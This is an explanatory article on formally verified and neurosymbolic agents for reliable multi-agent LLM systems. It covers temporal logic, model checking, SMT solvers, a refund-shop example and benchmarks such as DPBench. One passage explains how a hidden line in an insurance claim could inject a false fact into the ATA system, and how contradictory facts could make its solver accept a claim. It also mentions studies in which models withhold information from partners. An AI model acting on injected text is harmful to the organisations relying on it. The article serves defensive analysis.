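# Neurosymbolic and Formally Verified Agents for Reliable Multi-Agent Collaboration

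## Agents, specifications and proofs

A formally verified agent is a program that chooses its own actions and has been mathematically proved to follow a stated rule. A neurosymbolic agent combines a learned neural network with explicit rules, logic, search or programs. The two approaches are often used together because it is much easier to prove things about an agent's explicit parts than about its network. Researchers propose both as remedies for failures in groups of AI agents. Agents that work together can wait on each other forever, overwrite each other's work, or jointly break a rule that none of them breaks alone, and an agent may have no way to tell which of the others to trust.

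The proposal uses tools from formal verification, a branch of computer science decades older than language models. Formally verifying a system means proving that a model of the system meets a specification in every case the model allows. The specification is an exact statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. The resulting guarantee consists of the proved property and the assumptions the proof depends on. People tend to quote the property and omit the assumptions, which is a mistake because most practical problems come from the assumptions.

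### Agents and a running example

Broadly, an agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. An LLM agent makes these choices using a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes the model as a reasoning engine that selects and orders tool calls (requests to other programs, such as a database or a payment service), sub-tasks or robot movements. The survey calls the resulting sequence of actions a plan.

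A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a shared setting and affect one another, whether or not they have the same owner. The term comes from research of the 1980s and 1990s, which expected an intelligent agent to react to its surroundings, take initiative, and interact socially with other agents. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) accept that language models react and take initiative, but find that they mostly lack the social ability. Developers train the models in isolation to serve users, and cooperation comes from a prompt or from an outside program that coordinates them. The paper adds that most LLM systems run their agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel. Classical agents run concurrently, each at its own pace, so one may receive new data before it has finished processing the last batch.

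Suppose an online shop handles refunds through three agents. A customer agent, which may belong to the buyer, files refund claims. An approver agent judges them, and a payment agent sends the money. The shop wants four things:

- **R1.** The payment agent never pays a claim before the approver has approved that claim.
- **R2.** The payment agent never pays a claim twice.
- **R3.** Every claim eventually gets an answer.
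- **R4.** The customer agent and the approver cannot together bring about an undeserved payment.

### Testing, verification, validation and certification

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and observing the results. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats testing as one means of both verification, which compares the design and implementation with the stated requirements, and validation, which checks whether the system delivers the result people wanted. Formal verification is a stricter form of verification. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines it as assessing whether a specification in formal logic is true of a formal description of the system.

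Even if ten thousand test claims produce no double payment, the next one might. A proof of R2 covers every claim the model can represent, but even with this proof, the shop can lose money in the way R2 was meant to prevent. Suppose the specification identifies a claim by its number, and a buyer files for the same broken kettle under two numbers. The payment agent pays each number once, which satisfies R2, but the shop has paid twice for one kettle. Catching this requires validation, which a proof cannot fully replace because someone has to compare the formal statement with an intention that exists only in people's heads.

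In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe certification as a process in which developers verify a system against essential requirements that a regulator has set. A certificate is therefore only as strict as those requirements. If they include R1 and R2 but not R4, a certified refund system may still be open to collusion.

### Safety, liveness and coalitions

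Requirements are usually sorted into safety and liveness properties, a distinction that dates from the 1970s. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized it. The paper treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and defines a property as a set of such runs. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P, so a violation occurs at an identifiable point in the run. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole run in P.

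R1 and R2 are safety properties. Once a second payment has left the account, for example, nothing later in the run can make R2 true. R3 is a liveness property. An answer may still arrive after a month of silence, so no one can establish from a finite log that the agents have broken R3. Rewriting R3 as "every claim gets an answer within three days" turns it into a safety property, because the third day ending without an answer is an identifiable bad event.

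Alpern and Schneider also class freedom from deadlock as safety. It qualifies because a deadlock is a recognisable state, in which agents wait on one another and none can proceed, even though it may seem like a failure of progress. Freedom from deadlock does not ensure R3 either, because the approver and the customer agent could send a claim back and forth for more documents without end.

Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as the number of undecided claims ahead of yours in the queue, and shows that it keeps decreasing until your claim's turn comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the proof of any property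 can be split into a safety proof and a liveness proof.

Temporal logic is the usual language for writing such properties. Its main operators are "always" (□ or G), "eventually" (◇ or F) and "until" (U). R3 becomes "always, if the customer agent has filed claim c, then eventually c has an answer". R2 becomes "always, if the payment agent pays c, then from the next step on it never pays c again". "p until q" means that q happens at some point and p holds at every moment before it. R1 needs a weaker version of "until", under which either c stays unpaid until c is approved, or c stays unpaid forever. With the ordinary "until", the formula "c is unpaid until c is approved" would require the approver to approve every claim, including fraudulent ones. Alpern and Schneider use the ordinary "until" as their example of a property that mixes safety and liveness.

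R1, R2 and R3 can each be judged on a single complete run, but R4 concerns what two agents have the power to do. It requires that the customer agent and the approver have no joint strategy, meaning a plan for what each will do in every situation, that leads to an undeserved payment whatever the payment agent does. The shop can learn little about this from a clean history, since the two may have had such a strategy all along without using it. The other requirements don't imply R4 either. Suppose the customer agent claims for a kettle that never broke, and the approver approves the claim. Approval comes before payment, the payment agent pays once, and the claim gets its answer, so the other requirements are met even though the shop has made an undeserved payment.

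Statements about what a coalition can achieve need a richer language, such as alternating-time logic, which *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2023) names as one of the logics for specifying multi-agent systems. Read literally in this logic, R4 is true if the payment agent *could* refuse the bad claim, even if its program never does. The model therefore has to specify how the payment agent actually behaves before a proof of R4 is worth much.

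### Three ways of proving

Model checking automatically examines every state a model can reach. The user supplies a model M, which is a map of states and the steps between them, and a formula φ, and the checker determines whether M satisfies φ. For example, a payment agent handling one claim might have the rule "if the claim is approved and no confirmation has arrived from the bank, send the money". The checker works through the possible orders of events and finds one in which the claim is filed and approved, the money is sent, the confirmation is lost, and the money is sent again. It returns that run as a counterexample to R2. For R3, it searches for a cycle of states that the agents could repeat forever with the claim still open. The drawback is that the number of states grows quickly. If a claim can be in four states, ten independent claims have 4¹⁰ joint states, a little over a million,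 and each additional claim multiplies the total by four.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. To prove a property, one asks the solver for a case that violates it, and the property holds if no such case exists. Suppose the shop allows partial refunds, and the total refunded must never exceed the price p. The payment agent has already refunded t, with t ≤ p, and its rule permits a further refund r whenever r ≤ p. Asked whether t + r can exceed p, the solver returns p = 50, t = 30, r = 30, which shows that the rule is faulty. Changing the rule to r ≤ p − t makes the constraints contradictory, so no violation exists for any price or amount. Since the total starts at zero and every permitted refund keeps it within the price, staying within the price is an invariant, which the solver has helped prove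 for infinitely many cases without listing them. However, for some kinds of constraint, such as those that multiply unknown whole numbers together, no general method always finishes with a verdict.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks that every step of a formal proof follows from its rules. Suppose the payment agent keeps a ledger of the claims it has paid, pays only claims that are absent from it, and enters each claim in the same step in which it pays. The proof of R2 is by induction on the number of actions. After zero actions there are no payments and the ledger is empty. If the ledger lists exactly the paid claims, each of them once, after n actions, then the next action either pays and enters a claim that is missing from the ledger or pays nothing, so the same holds after n + 1 actions. The theorem covers any number of claims, whereas a model checker usually needs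 a fixed number. Writing such proofs takes labour, and in 2013 Dennis and colleagues described theorem proving for systems that combine software with physical motion as generally time-consuming work for highly skilled users.

How far to trust a positive or negative result from any of these methods depends on whether the method is sound and complete. A method is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true of the model. Verifiers often give up some precision to stay sound by over-approximating, which means the model allows everything the real system can do and some things it can't. A property that holds in the larger model also holds in the real system, but some alarms will be false. For example, if the model lets the approver give any answer to any claim, the checker will report that the approver might approve a claim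 with no receipt, even if the real approver never would. A survey by Dantas and colleagues found no approach for LLM agents that is sound, complete and scalable while also keeping its specifications true to their meaning and the agents useful.

Even a sound method depends on a trusted base, which is the software, hardware and assumptions that must be right for its guarantees to hold. For the ledger proof, this base includes four things that do not appear in the theorem: the core of Lean that checks the steps, the translation from the proved model to the running code, the assumption that the database records and pays as one step, and the assumption that the bank does not execute the same order twice.

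### Verifying agents whose rules were readable

Researchers were proving properties of agents long before language models existed. Michael Wooldridge and others set out the classical notion of an intelligent agent in the mid-1990s, and much of the verification work that followed focused on one design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be wrong; its desires are its long-term goals; and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a sample rule that anyone can read to see why the agent acts as it does. If the agent has the goal of eating, and believes that it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and records the belief that it has eaten.

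A model checker can also verify agent programs, given the right interpreter. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) traces the first significant work on this to AgentSpeak, an early BDI language, and the first comprehensive approach to a framework called MCAPL. MCAPL's checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program through every possible execution, so there is no separate model that might differ from the code, but this is slower than ordinary model checking.

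Dennis and colleagues tried the method on two simulated rescue robots, one that searches rubble for a buried person and one that lifts the rubble away. They gave the searcher every combination of perceptions and proved, on a three-by-three grid, that if it never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays put. For the team, they examined each robot separately. The searcher sends a message if it believes it has found someone, and the lifter, on receiving such a message, comes to believe that the person is free. They combined the two results by assuming that messages arrive.

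These theorems depend on what the agent believes, which may be false. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects. Because nobody can model the real world exactly, they aimed to show that an agent never knowingly chooses a dangerous option. For the refund system, a proof in this style would establish that the payment agent never pays a claim it believes to be unapproved, but the agent could still pay an unapproved claim if a forged message led it to believe the claim was approved.

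The approach also depended on keeping the decision-maker small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher told Muehlhauser that high-level rules stay fairly readable as their number grows, but that the proof methods do not scale so well. He hoped that a thousand rules, or even a hundred, would be enough. The method is still used within those limits. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) uses a BDI agent partly because AJPF can exhaustively check the code the agent will run.

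These methods assume that an agent's decision rules can be read, which is not true of language models. In the design that Fisher, Dennis and Webster described, neural networks in a lower layer handled continuous control, such as keeping an aircraft steady, while a readable agent above them made the important choices. They had already warned that the reasons for a neural controller's actions are often opaque. In an LLM agent, the neural network makes the important choices too. Its decision rule is spread across billions of numerical weights, and no line reads "if approved and not yet paid, then pay". A prompt can include that sentence, but the model may not follow it. La Malfa and colleagues note that many models vary their output even at the settings meant to prevent it.

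A model checker can handle variation, since it can explore several possible outcomes of a step as easily as one, but it lacks a short description of which outcomes are possible. Without that description, a verifier can treat the language model as a box that may return any answer, and Dantas and colleagues report that some systems do roughly this. R1 and R2 can still hold under this assumption, provided that ordinary code checks the approval and the ledger before any money moves. R3 does not hold unless other code closes the claim when a deadline passes, because a box that may return any answer may also keep requesting one more document forever.

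## The argument that verified agents collaborate more reliably

Ordinary code can enforce R1 and R2 around a language model even if the model might return any answer. Advocates of verification extend this idea from one shop's rules to groups of agents in general. Their argument has six premises:

- **P1.** Groups of agents often fail because of how they are organised, and not because one agent gave a wrong answer.
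- **P2.** Tests cover only a few of the possible orders of events.
- **P3.** Better models alone will not remove these failures.
- **P4.** Developers can prove that a symbolic part keeps a rule whatever the neural part outputs.
- **P5.** Developers can combine guarantees for the parts into a guarantee for the group.
- **P6.** Agents can rely on one another's guarantees.

Advocates conclude that groups of verified agents will collaborate more reliably. The first three premises are about how groups fail, so experiments and simple counting provide direct evidence about them. The last three are about what proofs can achieve and depend on the technical results that follow. The argument also rests on the unstated premise that people can write the relevant failures down as violations of a formal specification.

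### Who makes the case

Advocates usually defend only parts of this argument. Byron Cook leads the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and works part-time for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In an interview with Nihill, *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, he imagined a chatbot that books your tickets and gives you an independently checkable record of why its decisions were right. This would help with P6. Cook also said that automated reasoning is less useful for ambiguous questions, such as whether an experimental idea in physics is true. He has a commercial interest in the method, since his group builds such tools for Amazon.

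Researchers in multi-agent security, who study attacks that spread or arise through interactions between agents, mainly support P1. In *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent that is harmless alone may leak secrets or break policy after a message from an untrusted peer. They want the field to pause large-scale deployment until it has defences, including shared ways of authenticating agents across organisations. Their paper therefore gives more support to the claim that the problem exists than to the claim that proofs would solve it.

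*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, devotes a section to verification and makes multi-agent stability one of ten principles for managing agents. However, it describes verification as assessing whether a system works as specified, which is broader than proof and includes multi-agent red-teaming, in which testers attack several agents working together. Its summary describes practice around multi-agent systems as "still an area of ongoing research". The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who took part as individuals. Their employers have a commercial interest in making agents more reliable, since, according to the summary, doubts about agents' reliability are holding back adoption.

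### Do groups fail because of how they are organised?

The best-known evidence for P1 is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues presented in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). MAST lists 14 ways groups of LLM agents fail, such as repeating a step or ignoring another agent's input. For the conference version, the team derived the list from 150 traces (records of everything the agents wrote and did). Human experts labelled traces and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. In the latest version of the paper, about 44% of the failures are system design issues, 32% are misalignment between agents, and 24% are failures to check the result properly.

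These shares support P1 less strongly than they seem to, because the categories record what went wrong and not what caused it. For example, an agent that disobeys its task specification counts as a system design issue, although a better model might have obeyed. It's also unclear how many of the failures a formal specification could capture. A program can detect a repeated step by comparing actions, but it can't easily detect that an agent should have asked for clarification, because that depends on what a message meant and what the agent needed to know.

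*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) introduces 120 bomb-defusal puzzles for three agents. One agent sees the bomb but cannot hear, another holds the manual but can only gesture with emoji, and the third can cut the wires but cannot see. GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when one agent had all the information and tools, but 41% as a team of three. Since the model and the puzzles were the same, most of the gap must come from dividing the work. However, communication between the agents was unusually restricted, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about agents that can write to each other.

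Groups can also lose a right answer that one member already has. In one case from a prediction-market experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident forecast without checking that the earlier ones had found real evidence.

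A single agent may be a good choice for many tasks, since Cemri and colleagues observe that groups often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks. But the shop cannot merge its approver with the buyer's agent, because the two have different interests and private information.

MAST is least informative about groups like these. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, the program that coordinates them. Some of the failures in MAST, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own records. MAST also omits failures that arise only between separate agents. For example, an agent may never discover that another agent has the ability it needs.

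### The dining philosophers

The effect of organisation is easier to isolate in the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1971. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat and puts them down afterwards. If all five pick up their left fork and wait for the right one, they wait forever.

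DPBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests LLM agents on this puzzle. At each step a philosopher can grab its left or right fork, release its forks or wait. The default prompt describes the deadlock and asks the agents to avoid it. In the main condition all five philosophers act at once and cannot exchange messages. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets below show roughly which true rates are compatible with so few episodes.

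| Player | Episodes per condition | Deadlock, acting at once | Deadlock, taking turns | Group meals per step, acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% (34.2–74.2) | 60.0% (38.7–78.1) | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% (48.1–85.5) | 25.0% (11.2–46.9) | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.271 |
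| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.146 |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0.0% (0.0–11.4) | 0.303 |

Random play deadlocked less often than any model when all the philosophers acted at once. All five philosophers in a game are copies of one model with the same instructions and equivalent views of the table, so when one reaches left, the others tend to do the same. Random choices break this symmetry by accident. But the interval for GPT-5.2 overlaps the one for random play, and three of the models produced more meals than random play did, so it would be wrong to say that the models coordinated worse than chance.

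The benchmark's developers then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, and changed its circumstances.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting at once | Episodes | Deadlock | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90.0% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before acting | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.557 |
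| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85.0% (64.0–94.8) | 0.146 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Prompt to vary the timing of grabs | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Prompt with a fixed grabbing order | 20 | 0.0% (0.0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

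One round of messages probably does little because the philosophers announce their plans simultaneously and cannot revise them. Three rounds let them settle who goes first but require four to five times as many model calls. The resource-ordering prompt, which fixes the order in which each philosopher picks up forks, requires no extra calls. It numbers the philosophers from 0 to 4 and tells even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. A philosopher whose first fork is unavailable waits without taking the other.

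A short proof shows that this order rules out circular waiting. In a circular wait, every philosopher holds exactly one fork and needs the fork that a neighbour holds. If one philosopher holds its left fork, the neighbour on that side must also hold its own left fork, because the fork between them is taken. Repeating this step around the table shows that everyone holds a left fork. By the same reasoning, if one philosopher holds its right fork, everyone does. But under the grabbing order, a philosopher with one fork always holds its first one, which is the right fork for even-numbered philosophers and the left fork for odd-numbered ones. The table seats both kinds, so a circular wait cannot occur.

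The proof rules out a circular wait in every episode, provided that the philosophers obey the order, whereas twenty episodes without a deadlock are compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. A prompt can't guarantee that they obey, but a program that refuses any out-of-order grab would enforce the order, so the proof would apply whatever the model outputs. Message protocols that are proved to be deadlock-free apply the same approach to conversations.

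Preventing deadlock does not ensure fairness. The fixed order produced the most meals of any five-philosopher condition, but it shared them out least evenly in the benchmark. In the refund system, an equivalent rule could keep claims moving while one buyer waits far longer than the rest.

DPBench concludes that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate or deadlock. The second table supports the claim about protocol, at least for Gemini. The first table contradicts the claim about capability, because the deadlock rate under a single protocol ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the model. The experiment does support P1, which says only that organisation is *often* to blame.

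### Orders of events that tests miss

P2 rests mostly on counting. Three agents that take five steps each can interleave their steps in 15!/(5!)³, or 756,756, ways. With ten steps each, there are about 5.6 trillion ways.

Tests also cover some orders far more often than others. Suppose the shop runs two copies of the payment agent, and both receive the same approved claim. Each copy checks the ledger, pays, and then records the payment. These six steps can interleave in 20 ways. The shop avoids paying twice only if one copy records its payment before the other checks the ledger, which happens in 2 of the 20. A developer who tests when traffic is light may see only those two orders, because each copy finishes before the next message arrives. The other 18 may appear when traffic is heavy.

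If two neighbouring steps don't affect each other, swapping them changes nothing, so one test can stand for many orders. Model checkers use the same fact to save work. But someone has to establish that the steps are independent. This is harder with LLM agents than with conventional software, because a model's next message can depend on everything it has read so far, including the order in which the messages arrived.

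Another reply is that the shop can tolerate failures if they are rare enough. A standard rule of thumb is that if n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean test claims, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or about two failures a week for a shop that handles 1,000 claims a day. Many shops could accept that. However, the calculation assumes that real claims resemble the test claims, and a fraudster who finds a sequence of events that causes a failure will reproduce it deliberately.

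So P2 is true, and it matters most when failures are expensive or someone profits from causing them. But a proof can miss some of the same failures that tests miss. For example, if the model has only one copy of the payment agent, the proof will miss the double payment too.

### Will better models solve coordination?

P3 is the most contested of the first three premises, and evidence about it goes out of date quickly. Developers have since replaced all five models in DPBench with newer ones. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested some later models on a five-philosopher version of the puzzle, with 30 episodes per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%.

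The two experiments differ too much to conclude safely that Claude improved, though its deadlock rate fell from 60% when taking turns in DPBench to 10% here, or that GPT got worse. In the later experiment, the philosophers take turns in an order that changes every round, the game lasts only five rounds, and only a full circular wait counts as a deadlock. DPBench also counts long stalls, which account for Claude's poor result there, because its philosophers kept waiting when they could have acted. Still, the newer models in the later experiment deadlocked in a famous puzzle that was solved decades ago, even though the prompt warned them about deadlock.

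Low deadlock rates can mislead as well. In the same experiment, Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate. It still scored 0.83, while GPT-5.4, whose philosophers did eat, scored 0.45. The scoring formula gives a large bonus to any episode without a deadlock, even if nothing happens in it.

The best evidence for the view that more capable models will solve coordination comes from the bomb-defusal puzzles. Li and colleagues ran seven recent models as teams, with success rates from 20% for Qwen-3.8-Flash to 86% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Letting Qwen reason at length before answering raised its rate from 20% to 60%. Hints about how to communicate did not help GPT-5.6-Luna, even when they named the roles and prescribed a procedure. A better model or more reasoning helped more than a better protocol, the reverse of Gemini's result in DPBench. The strongest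 models available in October 2026 were not among the seven and might do better still.

Other studies find that a model's general capability poorly predicts how well it works with others. In *CRAFT* (2026), several agents see a structure from different sides and direct a builder. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-4.1-Mini made less progress than most open-weight models, although Gemini-3-Flash ranked first of all 15 models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) finds that performance does not rise steadily with model size, even within one model family.

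*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) suggests one reason. The study uses a game in which sharing information carries no penalty and the instructions ask agents to help one another. It automates one side of the communication at a time to distinguish unwillingness from inability. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, while explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that were willing but less able. So different models may need different remedies, such as rewards or protocols.

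Some failures may also have remedies that take less work than proofs. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which compares 11 models working alone and in pairs, concludes that changes to the prompt can fix several kinds of conversational failure, such as not asking a partner for missing information, but not failures of reasoning. Cemri and colleagues don't expect better communication protocols to be enough, and they conjecture, without having shown it, that better models won't be enough either.

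One argument for P3 does not depend on any particular model. Suppose the five philosophers are identical, have equivalent views, act simultaneously and never choose at random. Then they always do the same thing, however intelligent they are. They can't all eat at once, because five forks are enough for only two, so nobody ever eats. To avoid this, they need a difference between them, such as names or numbers, and a shared convention for using it. A clever agent could work this out and decide to reach right while the others reach left, but if all five copies reason this way, they all reach right and deadlock.

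Real agents have names, some randomness and usually a way to talk, so capable models may well agree on a convention by themselves. Failures would then be rarer, but it would still be unclear whether the convention works in every case. P3 is therefore weak as a forecast that coordination failures will persist at today's rates. It is easier to defend as the more modest claim that improving a model is not enough to prove that a failure is impossible.

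### What the last three premises need

One objection to P4 is that a symbolic part controls only the actions that pass through it, and often relies on information from the neural part. Code can block every payment that lacks an approval, but if the approver is a language model that accepted a forged receipt, the code will let the payment through. An agent can also satisfy a safety rule by doing nothing, much as the Mistral philosophers mostly avoided deadlock without eating. Defenders can answer that developers should choose rules about facts that the code itself records, such as which claims are in the ledger, and should prove separately that the system makes progress. Whether enough useful rules have this form depends on where a system's neural and symbolic parts connect.

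The objection to P5 is that sound components can form an unsound system. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, and concludes that checking each component cannot replace checking the system. For example, a dining philosopher who picks up the left fork, waits for the right one, eats and puts both down is doing nothing wrong, yet five philosophers who do this can starve. But the grabbing order shows that sound components can also form a sound system, since no circular wait can occur when each philosopher follows that local rule.

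Developers generalise this with assume-guarantee contracts, which specify what a component guarantees if its surroundings behave as assumed. Suppose the approver guarantees that it will request documents once the customer agent confirms that it has them, and the customer agent guarantees that it will confirm once it receives a request. Each agent waits for the other, so the claim never progresses even though both contracts are satisfied. Methods for proving properties of a group of agents must rule out such circular dependencies.

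P6 faces a problem of trust. Ko and colleagues point out that agents with different owners lack a common authority, so they cannot easily verify one another's identities, and an impostor can claim any guarantee. With a record it can check for itself, like the one Cook imagines, the receiving agent would not have to trust the sender's claims. But the approver would also need evidence that the proved program is the one running on the buyer's computer. The British funding agency ARIA supports research on proofs between agents with different owners through its Scaling Trust programme.

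## What makes an agent neurosymbolic, and when that yields a guarantee

According to P4, developers can prove that a symbolic part keeps a rule whatever the neural part outputs. This is true of only some neurosymbolic agents, because the working definition requires an explicit part alongside the network but does not require that part to control what the agent does.

### What the term covers

According to *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025), the field has no generally accepted formal definition. *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI* (Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of 34 specialists, leaves open whether language models count as neurosymbolic by themselves and how tightly the neural and symbolic parts must be connected. Henry Kautz proposed six types of neurosymbolic AI in 2020. As Renkhoff and colleagues describe the broadest type, it includes any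 network that takes in symbols and puts out symbols, which covers every language model.

De Smet and De Raedt propose a stricter definition, in which a system combines a logic with a network's beliefs. Take the rule "if the payment agent pays, the claim is approved", and suppose a network gives a probability of 0.3 that the agent pays and 0.8 that the claim is approved. If the two are independent, there are four possible worlds:

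| World | Belief | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, approved | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Yes |
| Paid, not approved | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | No |
| Not paid, approved | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Yes |
| Not paid, not approved | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Yes |

Neurosymbolic inference adds up the beliefs in the worlds where the rule holds, which gives 0.94. In general, F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω), where ω ranges over the worlds, l selects those that satisfy the formula φ, and b is the network's belief. With infinitely many worlds, the sum becomes an integral. The number of worlds in the sum doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so 30 facts produce over a billion.

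This system is neurosymbolic even in the strict sense, but its output is a 94% belief that the rule holds, which is not a guarantee. To tell whether an agent offers a guarantee, it is more useful to ask whether the network's output can take effect without passing through the symbolic part, and whether the symbolic part relies on facts from the network. The answers differ across five common arrangements.

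### Translating a problem for a solver

A language model can turn a request into formal statements and leave the decision to a solver. Developers can then prove that the decision follows from the statements, but not that the statements match the request.

*ATA* (Peer and Stabinger, 2025) applies this to insurance claims, a task close to the shop's. Gemini-2.5-pro translates each contract's 20 to 50 pages of terms into logical rules once, and people can correct the rules. For each claim, the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash identifies the people involved and records facts about them from a fixed list, such as is_sick(Alice). An SMT solver then looks for a scenario that fits the rules and facts but leaves Alice uncovered. If no such scenario exists, ATA accepts the claim and lists the rules and facts that led to the decision. Otherwise it rejects the claim. The solver always reaches an answer because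 each claim involves finitely many people and things.

With uncorrected rules, ATA decided 72.94% of travel claims correctly. Peer and Stabinger then compared each rule with the contract, without looking at the test claims, and fixed missing clauses, missing predicates and ambiguous definitions. Accuracy rose to 87.17%, compared with 76.50% for Gemini-2.5-pro deciding the claims by itself. The travel set has 130 claims, but no whole number of correct answers out of 130 gives 72.94%, while 62 out of 85 does, so Peer and Stabinger may have scored only some of the claims. If they scored 85, the corrected system's lead over Gemini is about nine claims.

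Even the human-corrected system got about one claim in eight wrong, although the solver's reasoning was valid, so some of those errors must come from misreading the claims. Its accuracy fell to 76.19% when the still smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite read the claims.

Peer and Stabinger also claim that ATA is perfectly deterministic, and it gave identical results whenever they repeated the same input. The solver is deterministic by design, but the language model's consistency was only observed. When the same model decided travel claims directly, without reasoning first, its accuracy varied slightly between runs. Rewording the claims also made ATA's accuracy vary slightly. Determinism is useful for auditing, but it also means that if the system misreads a sentence, it will repeat the error whenever it gets the same input.

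They also claim that ATA is immune to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. They base this on ATA's design, not on attack experiments. The model can only fill in facts from the fixed list, so a malicious letter cannot add a rule or change how the solver reasons. They concede that an attacker could, at worst, alter the facts that reach the solver. But those facts decide who gets paid. If a line hidden in a claim leads the model to record is_sick(Alice), the solver will correctly prove that the contract covers her. ATA can send cases that rely on critical facts to a person, which helps if developers have marked the right facts as critical.

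The solver's test, as Peer and Stabinger describe it, has another gap. Suppose the model records both that Alice is sick and that she is not. No scenario fits both facts, so the solver finds none in which Alice lacks cover, and ATA accepts the claim. Peer and Stabinger note that claimants' letters often contain inconsistencies. Developers can close this gap by first having the solver check that the rules and facts are consistent.

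### Checking a model's proposals

A model can also propose actions that a symbolic checker accepts or rejects. Kambhampati and colleagues described an early version of this design for language models in 2024 and called it LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, external critics test it, and the errors they find go into the next prompt until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

If the checker is sound, every plan it accepts obeys the rules, however poor the model is. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the model will ever produce an acceptable plan. The checker will also accept a bad plan that breaks no rule, and retrying makes this more likely, because each attempt is another chance to produce a bad plan that the rules don't forbid.

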